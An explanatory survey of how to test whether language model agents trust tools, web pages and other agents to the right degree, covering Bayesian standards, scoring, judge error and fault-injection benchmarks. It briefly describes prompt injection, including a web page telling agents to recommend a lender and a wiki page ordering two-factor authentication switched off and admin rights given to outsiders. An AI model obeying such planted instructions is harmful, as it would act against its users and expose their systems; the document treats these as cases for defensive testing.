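# Testing whether language model agents trust tools, web pages and other agents to the right degree

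## What it means for an agent to trust its sources well

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Much of its information therefore comes from programs, web pages and other agents, which are wrong at different rates. Tests of source trust measure whether an agent relies more on sources that are more often right.

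In an invented example, a user asks an agent for one number, the monthly payment on a $20,000 loan at 6% a year, repaid in equal instalments over five years. The agent sends the standard formula to a calculator, which returns $386.66. It also opens an unsigned web page about loans of this size, which gives $433.33. Finally, it sends a second agent to read the lender's brochure, and that agent reports $368.66.

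A reader can work out by hand where the three figures came from. The calculator's figure is correct if the borrower pays interest only on the part of the loan still outstanding. The web page's author charged 6% on the full $20,000 for all five years, which comes to $6,000 of interest, and divided the $26,000 total by 60 months. The second agent swapped two digits. But the first agent has only the three numbers and some hints about where each one came from.

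### How a claim reaches the model

A model reads text and produces more text, so anything a source supplies must be added to the text the model reads. OpenAI (2025) describes how this works in the October 2025 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a role that records what produced it: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. A system or developer message lists the tools and explains how to write to them. To use a calculator, for example, the model writes a message addressed to it. Software outside the model runs the calculation, adds the result to the conversation as a tool message, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

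A program that fetches web pages is also a tool, so $386.66 and $433.33 both arrive under the same role. The second agent's report may too, depending on how the developer has connected the two agents. The role shows that the text did not come from the user, but not whether it came from a calculator or a stranger's web page. To tell those apart, the model needs reliability cues, meaning anything it can see that bears on how far to believe a source, such as the tool's name and description, the missing author, a record of earlier mistakes, or the plausibility of the number itself. Plausibility helps little here, because repaying $20,000 over 60 months costs $333.33 a month before interest, and all three figures exceed that by a believable amount.

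The agent still has to choose how to respond. It can report one figure, repeat the calculation, look for another page, ask the second agent to quote the line it read in the brochure, or tell the user that the sources disagree. Even if it never considers which source to trust, it makes that choice when it writes down a figure.

### Trust as something an agent does

From here on, trust means reliance shown in behaviour. An agent trusts a source to the extent that it uses the source's claims or chooses not to check them. This definition implies no inner feeling, and a tester can apply it without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

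A source's reliability is how often its claims of a given kind are correct. The kind of claim matters because a calculator is close to perfect on arithmetic but can't tell the agent whether this lender charges interest on the outstanding balance or on the original sum. If the contract specifies the original sum, the web page has the right figure, and the calculator's figure is wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

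Over-trust is relying on a source more than the available evidence warrants, and under-trust is relying on it less. Both are judged by the evidence the agent had, not by whether the source was right. Suppose a calculator that has never been wrong returns an incorrect but plausible loan payment in the normal format, with no error message (a silent error). An agent that passes the figure on has made a mistake, but it has not necessarily over-trusted the calculator. If the calculator instead returns $38,666 a month on a $20,000 loan, the figure itself is evidence of an error, and an agent that passes it on has over-trusted the calculator. An agent that copies its answer from an unsigned page without checking it may have over-trusted the page even if the page turns out to be right.

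Under-trust is easier to overlook than over-trust because it often ends in a correct answer. An agent that runs the same sum five times, or discards the calculator's result and does the arithmetic in its own text, wastes time and money and sometimes introduces an error that the tool would have avoided. Trust is calibrated when an agent relies more on sources that are more reliable, taking into account the stakes and the time and money a check takes. These factors also determine how much reliance is right in a given case, and calculating that amount is part of setting a standard.

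### Where the two-sided idea comes from

Long before language models existed, engineers and psychologists described these two errors in people who supervise machines. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named them misuse and disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

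Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. For example, if an alarm sounds in 99% of the hours with a fault and 1% of the hours without one, and one hour in 10,000 has a fault, then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The manufacturer can honestly advertise 99% accuracy, but an operator who learns to ignore the alarm has correctly noticed that it is usually false. Describing a tool to an agent by one overall accuracy figure can mislead the agent in the same way.

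John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, connected these errors to trust. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse. As one example of misuse, they described how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for about a day and ran aground because its crew didn't notice that the automated navigation system had malfunctioned. For disuse, they cited paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

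Lee and See also recognized that a correct average level of trust is not enough. They used *resolution* to mean how finely a person's trust varies with the automation's capability, and *specificity* to mean whether that trust is tied to particular components and adjusts to changes over time. Both ideas apply to agents. An agent that accepts 80% of what it reads, whether from calculators or anonymous pages, might rely on its sources about the right amount on average but would still judge them poorly.

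Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over so neatly to agents. They define trust as an attitude that guides reliance, which is behaviour, without fully determining it. Workload, perceived risk and people's confidence in their own ability also affect whether they rely on a machine. Researchers can measure people's attitude separately with a questionnaire. A tester who defines an agent's trust as behaviour loses that separate measurement, and the behaviour can still have other causes. An agent may skip a check because it has used up its tool calls, or because nothing in its instructions suggests that checking is permitted. The tester therefore has to hold such conditions fixed while varying the source, because otherwise a difference in reliance may have nothing to do with how reliable the source looked.

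### Trust, stated confidence and obedience

An agent's stated confidence in its own answer is easy to mistake for trust in a source. An agent that takes a figure from a web page and tells the user "$433.33, though I am not certain" has expressed doubt but still relied on the page. An agent can also reject the page, calculate the figure itself and state it with far more certainty than its record at arithmetic justifies. Researchers call stated confidence calibrated when, for example, answers given at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration describes the agent's answers as a group, and doesn't show which source the agent used or whether it would have relied on a worse one just as readily.

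The other property is obedience to instructions found in a source. The web page might also contain a line telling AI agents to recommend a certain lender. Planting such instructions is an attack called prompt injection, which tests of trust need to separate from ordinary error. An agent that ignores the line but copies $433.33 into its answer has passed a test of obedience and may well have failed a test of trust. An agent could also doubt the figure and still follow the instruction. The second agent's report contained no hidden instruction, so resistance to such instructions would not have caught the swapped digits.

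### What developers ask of their models

Two of the leading developers publish documents relevant to how agents should treat their sources, but these documents are far more definite about which instructions an agent should follow than about how much it should trust what it reads or is told.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. It came out in January 2026, replacing one from 2023, and the passages described here are from the text that was current in late November. It divides the parties to a conversation into principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and everyone and everything else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Tool results, documents and search results are not principals, and the constitution calls them "conversational inputs". When one Claude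 model directs others as subagents, what the subagents send back is also a conversational input.

*Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to use good judgment about such inputs. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty", but should be suitably sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It should treat instructions inside an input as information, not commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account and act on what its principals want.

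This is a brief statement of calibrated trust, in which an agent treats different sources differently and its trust in a good tool depends on the evidence. The document also gives some support for treating under-trust as an error. Askell and colleagues hold that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice, and they list checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the ways a model can be overcautious. Their "Calibrated" norm, however, mainly concerns how confidently Claude holds and states its beliefs.

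The passage lacks the detail a tester would need to turn it into a scoring rule. It doesn't specify how implausible a tool result must be before it counts as clear evidence of a fault, or how much scepticism an unsigned but well-argued page deserves. Its advice on other agents covers courtesy, suspicion towards those that show ill intent, and not having to follow their instructions, but only the general request for good judgment applies to an honest subagent that swaps two digits. More detailed guidance may exist. Askell and colleagues give the weighting of search results of differing reliability as an example of a subject for separate guidelines, and they add that Anthropic may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. An outside tester could therefore be measuring a model against a different standard from the one its developer used in training.

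In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked instructions by the authority of their source. The Spec's own fixed rules came first, followed by system, developer and user messages and then by defaults that context can override. Tool messages and quoted or untrusted text came last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model was to ignore them unless a higher-level instruction delegated authority to them. This rule makes sense only if it is about which instructions to follow, since an agent that ignored all tool output could not use its own calculator. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the whole ranking, the "chain of command", in the same way, as a method for deciding which instructions to follow. A source with no authority to give instructions can still provide highly reliable information.

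OpenAI published a substantial revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties as a separate item. Models are still supposed to ignore instructions embedded in web pages and documents by default, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

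The revision also has a new section called "Consider context carefully", which only partly supplies the missing standard for trust. It covers tool results, files, memories and earlier conversations, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should weigh the usefulness of such material against the risk that it is out of date or could be misread. Those are sound reasons to doubt a source, but the section is mainly about understanding what people want, not judging whether a web page is accurate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as guidance on how context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

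Two of the new examples come closer. In one, an agent has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. In the other, as Clubic recounts it, a user asks the model to apply the new security rules on a company's internal wiki, and the page includes an order to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model should pause and ask for confirmation, because someone may have hacked the page. A rule against obeying web pages does not settle the wiki case, because the user did tell the model to apply the rules on that page. The model has to judge whether the page is still what the user took it to be.

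Both cases are easy, however. Any competent bookkeeper would query the changed account number, and an order to open the company's systems to outsiders is about as clear a warning sign as a page can contain. Mowshowitz complains that many of the revision's new examples have overdetermined answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The complaint applies fairly strongly here, since we learn most about an agent's trust by testing it with sources that are slightly stale or wrong one time in ten.

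OpenAI's own testing of the Spec doesn't fill the gap either. OpenAI gives an automated grader the Spec, the conversation and a rubric, and the grader returns a compliance score from 1 to 7. This works where the Spec sets a standard that the rubric can encode, but it sets none for the loan. One agent might report $386.66 at once, and another might report it after spending ten minutes checking the contract. Neither company's published guidance determines which agent relied on the calculator to the right degree, because neither company puts a number on how often a source must be right, how much harm an error does or how much a check is worth. The tester has to supply those numbers.

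## Setting the standard and scoring against it

A tester first has to work out what a well-calibrated agent would do with the evidence it has. Suppose an agent repeats a faulty tool's wrong answer in 60 of 100 cases. A well-calibrated agent would have done so in close to 100 cases if the tool had rarely erred before and nothing gave these errors away, but in none if every answer was plainly absurd. A tester who decides on the right response only after seeing the results can interpret 60% as either too much trust or too little.

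### How far a claim should move the agent

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The model would answer B from memory, and its memory is right on 70% of such questions. A tool that is right 95% of the time returns A. Assume the tool's mistakes are independent of the model's.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, compares the two ways the tool could have given A. Either A is correct and the tool is right, with probability 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, or B is correct and the tool is wrong, with probability 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. The probability that A is correct is then 0.285 / 0.320, or 0.89. If A comes instead from a web page that is right 60% of the time, the two products are 0.18 and 0.28, and A's probability is only 0.39. An agent that must give one answer should therefore accept A from the tool but keep B when the page gives A, even though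 the page is right more often than not.

Odds are easier to work with when there are several sources. The odds on A start at 3 to 7, and a source that is right with probability *r* multiplies them by *r*/(1 − *r*), which is 19 for the tool and 1.5 for the page. Three independent pages that all give A multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, which raises A's probability to 0.59 and makes it the better answer. Three copies of one page leave it at 0.39, because the copies would agree whether the original was right or wrong. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives both results in a general form. A tester who shows an agent three agreeing pages must therefore decide whether they are copies and give the agent some sign of it, or the item will have no right response to score against.

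A source's claim is usually stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because a source that errs could have given any of several wrong ones. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for four options, which multiplies the odds by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). A source that is right 25% of the time is then guessing and should leave the odds unchanged, while one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 4.5. This assumes that the source's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If they all fall on one tempting option, the 60% source's claim for that option multiplies the odds by only 1.5, as it would with two options. In the loan example, charging interest on the full sum is an easy mistake, so a second page giving $433.33 would be weaker support than a second page agreeing on a figure that no common mistake produces.

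Guo and colleagues applied the standard to two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They told each model that a predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen a certain option, and measured how much more often the model then gave that option. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds by 361, a rise of 5.89 on a natural-log scale. The average rise was 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3 and 1.5. Both models also moved towards the predictor's option when the predictor's stated accuracy was 25% or lower. Without the standard, the experiment would have shown only that both models respond to the stated accuracy in the right direction. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the agents people deploy, but the method works for any model that a tester can run often enough.

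An agent can also over-rely on a source that it judges correctly, if it gives too little weight to the answer it already favours. Bayes' rule gives that answer a weight of 1, but Kawada and Kellis estimated that the nine models they measured on arithmetic problems gave it between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose the agent in the example weights its memory at 0.4 (on the log scale) and judges the 60% page perfectly. The probability of A, the page's answer, then comes out at 0.52, so the agent switches to it. The agent seems to have overrated the page, but it switched because it gave its own memory too little weight. To tell these two causes apart, the tester has to vary the source while holding the question fixed, and vary the model's prior support for the claim while holding the source fixed.

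The 70% figure could come from the model's own stated probabilities. *BASIL* (2025) compares how these change after the model sees new evidence with the change Bayes' rule requires. This tests consistency, so a model can pass even if its initial probabilities are wrong. If it claims to be 70% sure on questions it gets right only half the time, it will correctly calculate that it should favor its own answer over the 60% page, even though the page is more reliable. For a test of reliance, it is safer to use the model's measured accuracy on the same kind of question without any source.

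### When a check is worth its price

If the agent can check its answer, a perfect check is worth buying when the chance of error multiplied by the loss from an error exceeds the price of the check. After the tool returns A, the agent has about an 11% chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer costs the user $10, the expected loss is $1.09, so a check is worth buying at 50 cents but not at $2. After the single web page, the agent's best answer is B, with a 39% chance of error, so even the $2 check is worth buying. After three independent pages, the best answer is A, with a 41% chance of error. A check is worth slightly more than it was after one page, even though the agent has more evidence, because that evidence is almost evenly balanced.

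An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one, and it is worth nothing if no result could change the answer. For example, once the tool has returned A, checking a single page that is 60% reliable can't change the answer, because A would still have a probability of 0.84 if the page disagreed. Even when a check could change the answer, its fee may exceed its benefit. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which scores agents by expected cost, gives a case where the fee is 0.30 and the benefit is 0.046. How often an agent checks is therefore a poor measure of its calibration. A more useful test is to change the loss or the fee, keep the source the same, and see whether the agent's checking changes.

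### Four kinds of case

A full test needs reliable and unreliable sources, and each must make both correct and incorrect claims. The agent must also see a cue that distinguishes the reliable sources from the unreliable ones. The table gives the warranted response for each of the four combinations of source and claim. It assumes that the sources are the 95% tool and the 60% page, that the claim contradicts a memory that is right 70% of the time, and that nothing in the claim itself shows whether it is correct.

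| | Correct claim | Incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | Use it, or check it if the stakes justify the price | Use it, or check it if the stakes justify the price |
| Unreliable source | Keep the answer from memory, or check | Keep the answer from memory, or check |

The response is the same across each row because the agent cannot see which column it is in. A calibrated agent will therefore make mistakes in two cells, by adopting the reliable source's rare errors and by rejecting some of the unreliable source's correct claims. Comparing the rows shows whether the agent considers the source, and comparing the columns shows whether it catches errors by other means, such as knowing the answer or noticing an impossible value.

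A tester who doesn't control for whether claims are correct will confuse an agent's ability to judge sources with its ability to judge claims. Suppose an agent ignores sources but knows enough to accept 90% of correct claims and only 30% of incorrect ones. If one source is correct 95% of the time and another 60%, the agent will accept 87% of the claims from the better source and 66% from the worse one. It will seem to prefer the better source by 21 points without using the source labels. The gap disappears when the tester compares the sources separately on correct and incorrect claims.

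Each claim should also appear twice in the same words, once under the tool's name and once under the page's. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to study when models think an action is worth taking. It pairs each of two tools with each of two situations, for instance a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. All four questions require the same knowledge, and each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model can't score well by always favoring the humidifier. Pairing every source with every claim in a trust test likewise keeps an agent from scoring well by always trusting a calculator.

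Filling the four cells evenly while keeping the sources' labels true is hard. A source labelled 95% accurate makes only 50 errors in 1,000 claims. If the tester makes half of its claims wrong instead, the label becomes false, and an agent that sees many claims in one conversation would be right to stop believing it. One solution is to show each claim in a separate conversation, so that the agent can't count the source's errors, and then weight the results. The agent's accuracy with the 95% source is then 0.95 times its accuracy on correct claims plus 0.05 times its accuracy on incorrect claims.

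The cue about a source's reliability has to be specific enough to act on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tells the model that independent checks found the source's previous forecasts accurate 95% of the time, or 55% in the other condition. It then phrases the source's new claim in four different ways to guard against a result that depends on one wording. The cue is better placed in the developer's instructions than on the source's own web page, because anyone can write "95% accurate" on their own page, and an agent that disregards such a boast is not under-trusting the page.

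Some cues are in the claim itself. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave one source a claim backed by statistics that could not be true. All six models tested criticised such a claim when asked to review it by itself. But when the same claim appeared among four sources, the impossible statistics raised the source's influence almost as much as valid ones did. Noticing an error when asked to look for one is therefore weak evidence that an agent will notice it during ordinary work. A tester who calls an error "visible" should first show that the model can detect it.

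### Why planted errors are not enough

Many tests fill only the right-hand column of the table. They plant errors and count how many the agent repeats. This measures susceptibility, or how far wrong information gets through, which bears on how much damage a failing source could do. But it does not measure calibration, and an agent that believes nothing gets the best score. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether models that read images confirm false claims about location, similarly points out that a model that answers "no" to everything gets every false claim right, even if it cannot tell one place from another.

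The Bayesian agent would do very badly on such a test. If every item is one of the rare errors made by a tool that is right 95% of the time, and no cue exposes the error, the agent adopts it every time. It does so even when its memory held the right answer, because its memory is right only 70% of the time. A 100% adoption rate can therefore be warranted when no available cue could expose the errors.

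In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, first plainly and then with a sentence attributing one wrong option to some source. Among the questions a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often it switched to that option. Gemma 4 31B switched on 1.3% of these questions when the source was described as correct 20% of the time, and on 58.6% when it was described as correct 90% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%.

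If models are scored by how often they accept planted errors, GPT-5.4 is the safer model when the source is described as 90% accurate. But GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without help, so it would gain a great deal by following a source that really was right 90% of the time. Its resistance to the source may therefore be under-trust. Gemma, which answered 59% correctly without help, may also have followed the 90% source too rarely. The experiment cannot settle this, because the sources with stated percentages never gave a correct option. Ravikiran and Vohra acknowledge this limit and describe their result as sensitivity to the stated number, not calibration.

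They did include correct claims from two other sources, a majority of people and a subject expert. With the expert's correct option in the prompt, the models' combined accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 49.9% when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. But an expert's wrong option overturned 41.1% of previously correct answers. A model that ignored experts would have kept those answers but missed the 35-point gain from the correct options.

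### The scores

A test with all four cells yields several scores, and each needs a stated denominator.

| Score | What the tester counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Final answers that contain the planted false claim | Cases in which the agent received that claim |
| Override rate | Final answers that contain the planted false claim | The same cases, limited to items the model answers correctly without the source |
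| Clean-control accuracy | Correct final answers | The same items with a correct return |
| Checking rate | Cases in which the agent sought independent evidence before answering | All cases in the cell |
| Warning rate | Final answers that tell the user of a doubt or conflict | All cases in the cell |

The override rate is needed because the adoption rate includes errors that the source did not cause. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, GPT-5.4 gave the planted option in 21.4% of valid answers across four kinds of source, but in only 10.1% of those where it had started from the right answer. The other planted answers included some to questions it might have got wrong anyway. Override is also more clearly a fault than adoption, since the model had some means of finding the right answer.

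The reliability of a model's own answers depends on the rule for deciding that it "can" answer without the tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which reports both adoption and override rates, requires at least two correct answers in three attempts without the tool. A model guessing at random between two answers passes that rule half the time, so some overridden answers were ones the model did not reliably know. Models also change their answers for no apparent reason. Running the no-source condition a second time shows how often a model switches to the planted answer without having seen it, and an override rate of a few per cent means little without that figure.

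Clean controls, which show how an agent performs without a source, let a tester work out whether the source helps. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on its own, 95% of the time when a source gives it a correct claim, and 30% of the time when the claim is wrong. Kawada and Kellis derive the source's break-even reliability, which here is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 62%. Below that, the agent does better without the source. An agent that resisted more wrong claims while still using correct ones could benefit from less reliable sources. A tester can also measure directly whether a source helps. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) runs agents in a matched condition where the tool returns no evidence, and finds that persistently misleading feedback can leave them worse off than no feedback.

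The hard part of measuring the checking rate is deciding what counts as a check. Running the same sum again on a faulty calculator will probably produce the same wrong number, so the agreement adds no more evidence than a second copy of a web page. A check should count only if it could fail independently of the source. Warnings are useful only when they are selective. An agent that attaches a caution to every answer has a perfect warning rate on planted errors, but its users will soon learn to ignore the caution, as operators do with an alarm that is usually false. The tester should therefore report the warning rate on clean controls next to the rate on errors.

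### Separating discrimination from caution

None of these scores shows by itself whether an agent is good at telling sources apart or just generally cautious. Signal detection theory, from the psychology of perception, separates the two. In its model, the agent has some amount of evidence for each claim and accepts the claim when that evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, measures how far apart the evidence for good and bad claims lies, and response bias, written *c*, measures where the agent puts its threshold.

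Dong and colleagues give the usual formulas. Let *H* be the share of claims that the agent accepts among those that deserve it, and *F* the share it accepts among the rest. Then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.64. A *d′* of zero means that the agent accepts both kinds equally often. A negative *c* means that it leans towards accepting, and a positive *c* that it leans towards rejecting.

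Suppose two agents are tested on equal numbers of claims from reliable and unreliable sources. Agent A accepts 95% of the reliable claims and 70% of the unreliable ones. Agent B accepts 60% and 35%. The difference between the two rates is 25 percentage points for both agents, but B looks much safer if we count only the unreliable claims accepted.

| | Accepts, reliable | Accepts, unreliable | *d′* | *c* |
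|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Agent B | 60% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.07 |

By this measure, A is the better judge of sources, but it accepts claims too readily. If A kept its discrimination but adopted B's threshold, it would accept 69% of reliable claims and 27% of unreliable ones, which is better than B on both counts. This distinction matters when trying to improve a model, because a threshold may be easier to change than discrimination. Dong and colleagues adjusted models' internal activations and also trained models to imitate the adjusted versions. Both methods moved the threshold for acting without significantly changing how well the models recognised when to act.

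Even so, whether A is the better agent to use today depends as much on the mix of claims as on the harm each kind of error does. With equal numbers of the two kinds of claim, A and B do equally well if wrongly accepting a claim does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. A is better if wrong rejections do more harm, and B is better if wrong acceptances do. If 80% of the claims in a test deserve rejection, A responds correctly to 43% of all the claims and B to 64%. If 80% deserve acceptance, A gets 82% right and B gets 61%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the same point about assessing damaged buildings: when a benchmark contains many dangerous ones, a model that flags buildings more readily can gain accuracy with no improvement in discrimination.

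The verdict for A also assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. If an agent instead either recognises what kind of source it faces or guesses, the gap between its acceptance rates equals the share of sources it recognises, which is 25% for both A and B. A tester can find out which assumption fits by deliberately shifting the threshold, for example by changing the stated losses, and checking whether the distance between the curves or the gap between the acceptance rates stays constant.

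*Represented but misread* (2026) did this with models that judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved *c* in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly the same answer to every text whatever the stated share. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition was stuck at an extreme, *c* moved reliably every time and *d′* only three times. This is fairly good support for treating *c* and *d′* as separate, at least in that task. It also shows that *c* depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a tester should report an agent's caution together with the instructions that produced it.

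An agent that accepts every claim of one kind has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half an acceptance to each count and one case to each total. *FearCaut-Qwen* applies this to both rates so that it does not distort *c*. An agent that accepts 20 out of 20 then gets a rate of 97.6%, and one that accepts 50 out of 50 gets 99.0%, so *d′* depends partly on the number of items when rates are near 0% or 100%.

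The other problem is that *c* reflects any habit that favours one response, including a tendency to answer "no". Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "no" meant going ahead. In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution came from a tendency to answer "no" regardless of what it meant. In a trust test, the tester can ask both whether a claim is right and whether it is wrong, or avoid the problem by scoring what the agent does with the claim in its final answer.

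### Grading the answers

Scoring an answer requires checking whether it contains the planted claim. If the claim is a number, a short program can search for it, so testers should plant numerical claims when they can. Free text usually needs a second language model as judge, which also makes mistakes. The tester should write the judge's instructions before the run, including how to score an answer that gives both the true and the false value without choosing between them.

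Yang and colleagues checked their judge of web-search answers against the majority verdict of three people on 200 runs. The judge agreed with the majority on 98.5% of the runs, but people had found the planted claim adopted in only 31, and the judge missed three of those. Its sensitivity, the share of adoptions it recognised, was therefore 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-adoptions it recognised, was 100%.

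*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on examples that people have labelled, and using them to correct the score. The corrected rate is (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If a judge with these error rates reports 30% adoption, the corrected figure is about 33%. Because the sensitivity estimate comes from only 31 adoptions, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 97%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 31% to 40%, before counting any other uncertainty.

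A correction for a judge's errors that was worked out on one model's answers may not suit another's. A judge may score blunt answers accurately but hedged ones poorly, which would distort a comparison between a confident agent and a cautious one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a case in which the judge could barely tell right from wrong answers for one model, and several corrections produced a confident but wrong ranking of two models. It advises testers to justify using the same calibration for different models. The human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against a fallible annotator measures agreement with that annotator rather than correctness.

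### Repeated runs and honest intervals

An agent can respond differently to the same item each time, so one run per item is weak evidence of how it usually responds. To measure consistency, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and average (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The measure works equally well for adoption, with *p* as the share of runs in which the agent adopts the planted claim. An agent that adopts the claim in half its runs on every item scores 0, while one that always adopts it on half the items and never on the rest scores 1. Both have an adoption rate of 50%, but only the second agent's errors depend on the item, so a developer could look for what those items have in common.

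Repeated runs of one item are not independent evidence, and neither are items built from the same template. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 from each of 20 templates, and the correlation between items from the same template is 0.2. The 1,000 items then carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. An adoption rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, while the usual formula gives 3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar gap on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error that allowed for the grouping was three times the one that ignored it.

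Extra runs help only up to a point. In an example from Miller, with items of evenly spread difficulty, running each item twice cuts the variance of the average by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, adding new templates is better than adding more runs. When the same items appear under a reliable and an unreliable label, the tester should analyse the paired difference for each item, which needs no extra runs and removes much of the variation caused by some items being harder than others.

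For scores such as *d′*, which have no simple margin of error, a tester can use the bootstrap. This means drawing a new sample from the data at random, with replacement, recomputing the score, and repeating thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole groups, such as all the runs of a question or all the items on a passage. For a trust test, each group should be a template with all four of its cells. Twenty templates give only 20 groups, though, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual intervals become unreliable with small samples, including grouped ones. It recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

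## Testing an agent with faulty tools

Tools are the easiest source to test, because a tester can change what a tool returns and leave everything else alone. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output and the running environment in 15,456 test cases. Of the four, disturbed outputs lowered the seven models' performance the most.

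### Changing one return

In the loan example, the tester first records a run in which the agent sends the formula to the calculator, receives $386.66 and reports it. The tester then cuts the run just after the calculator's result, changes $386.66 to $396.66 and lets the agent continue. The text before that number is identical in both runs, so any consistent difference in what follows comes from the change.

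The difference has to be consistent because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The tester should therefore resume the run several times with the changed return and several times with the original, then compare the two groups.

The tester has to alter a tool output that the right answer depends on, and should leave the data behind the tool unchanged. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, use a proxy, a program that runs the real tool and edits only what the agent sees. In one example from their benchmark, ToxicBench, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the proxy returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The table still holds the right name, so the agent can find it by checking there.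 If they had altered the table, an agent that named the wrong store would have analysed its data correctly.

A tester can also start each run from the beginning and trigger the fault when the agent reaches a chosen point, but then the fault may never reach the agent. Kraishan's missing-tool fault fired in 71% of trials, because the agent never called the tool in the rest. In Tao and Yin's main experiment, between 74% and 86% of runs received a changed tool result, depending on the software framework around the model. Their overall success rates include the other runs, so they understate the harm to agents that did receive an error. Resuming a recorded run delivers the fault every time but limits the test to tasks that the agent has already done correctly.

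### How wrong the return should be

This line of testing goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a deliberately altered calculator result. The alterations replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so a correct answer of 25 might appear as 21, 205 or −25. The problem and the altered result came together in a single prompt, rather than partway through an agent's run. Accuracy fell as much as 47% below the same model's best accuracy without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

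Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject each result, and mixed in 300 correct results to catch models that rejected everything. Without any hint that the calculator might be faulty, GPT-4 judged 92% of the results correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly. So the models could recognise many errors that they failed to correct when they also had to give the answer.

The number of characters that differed from the true answer was a better predictor of whether the models rejected an error than its numerical size. All the models also rejected far fewer errors when the true answer was above about a million.

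If a faulty tool returns an absurd monthly payment, such as $38,666, the test shows whether the agent considers the tool's output. A wrong but plausible payment, such as $396.66, tests whether the agent checks the output, and is of little use if the agent has no way to do so.

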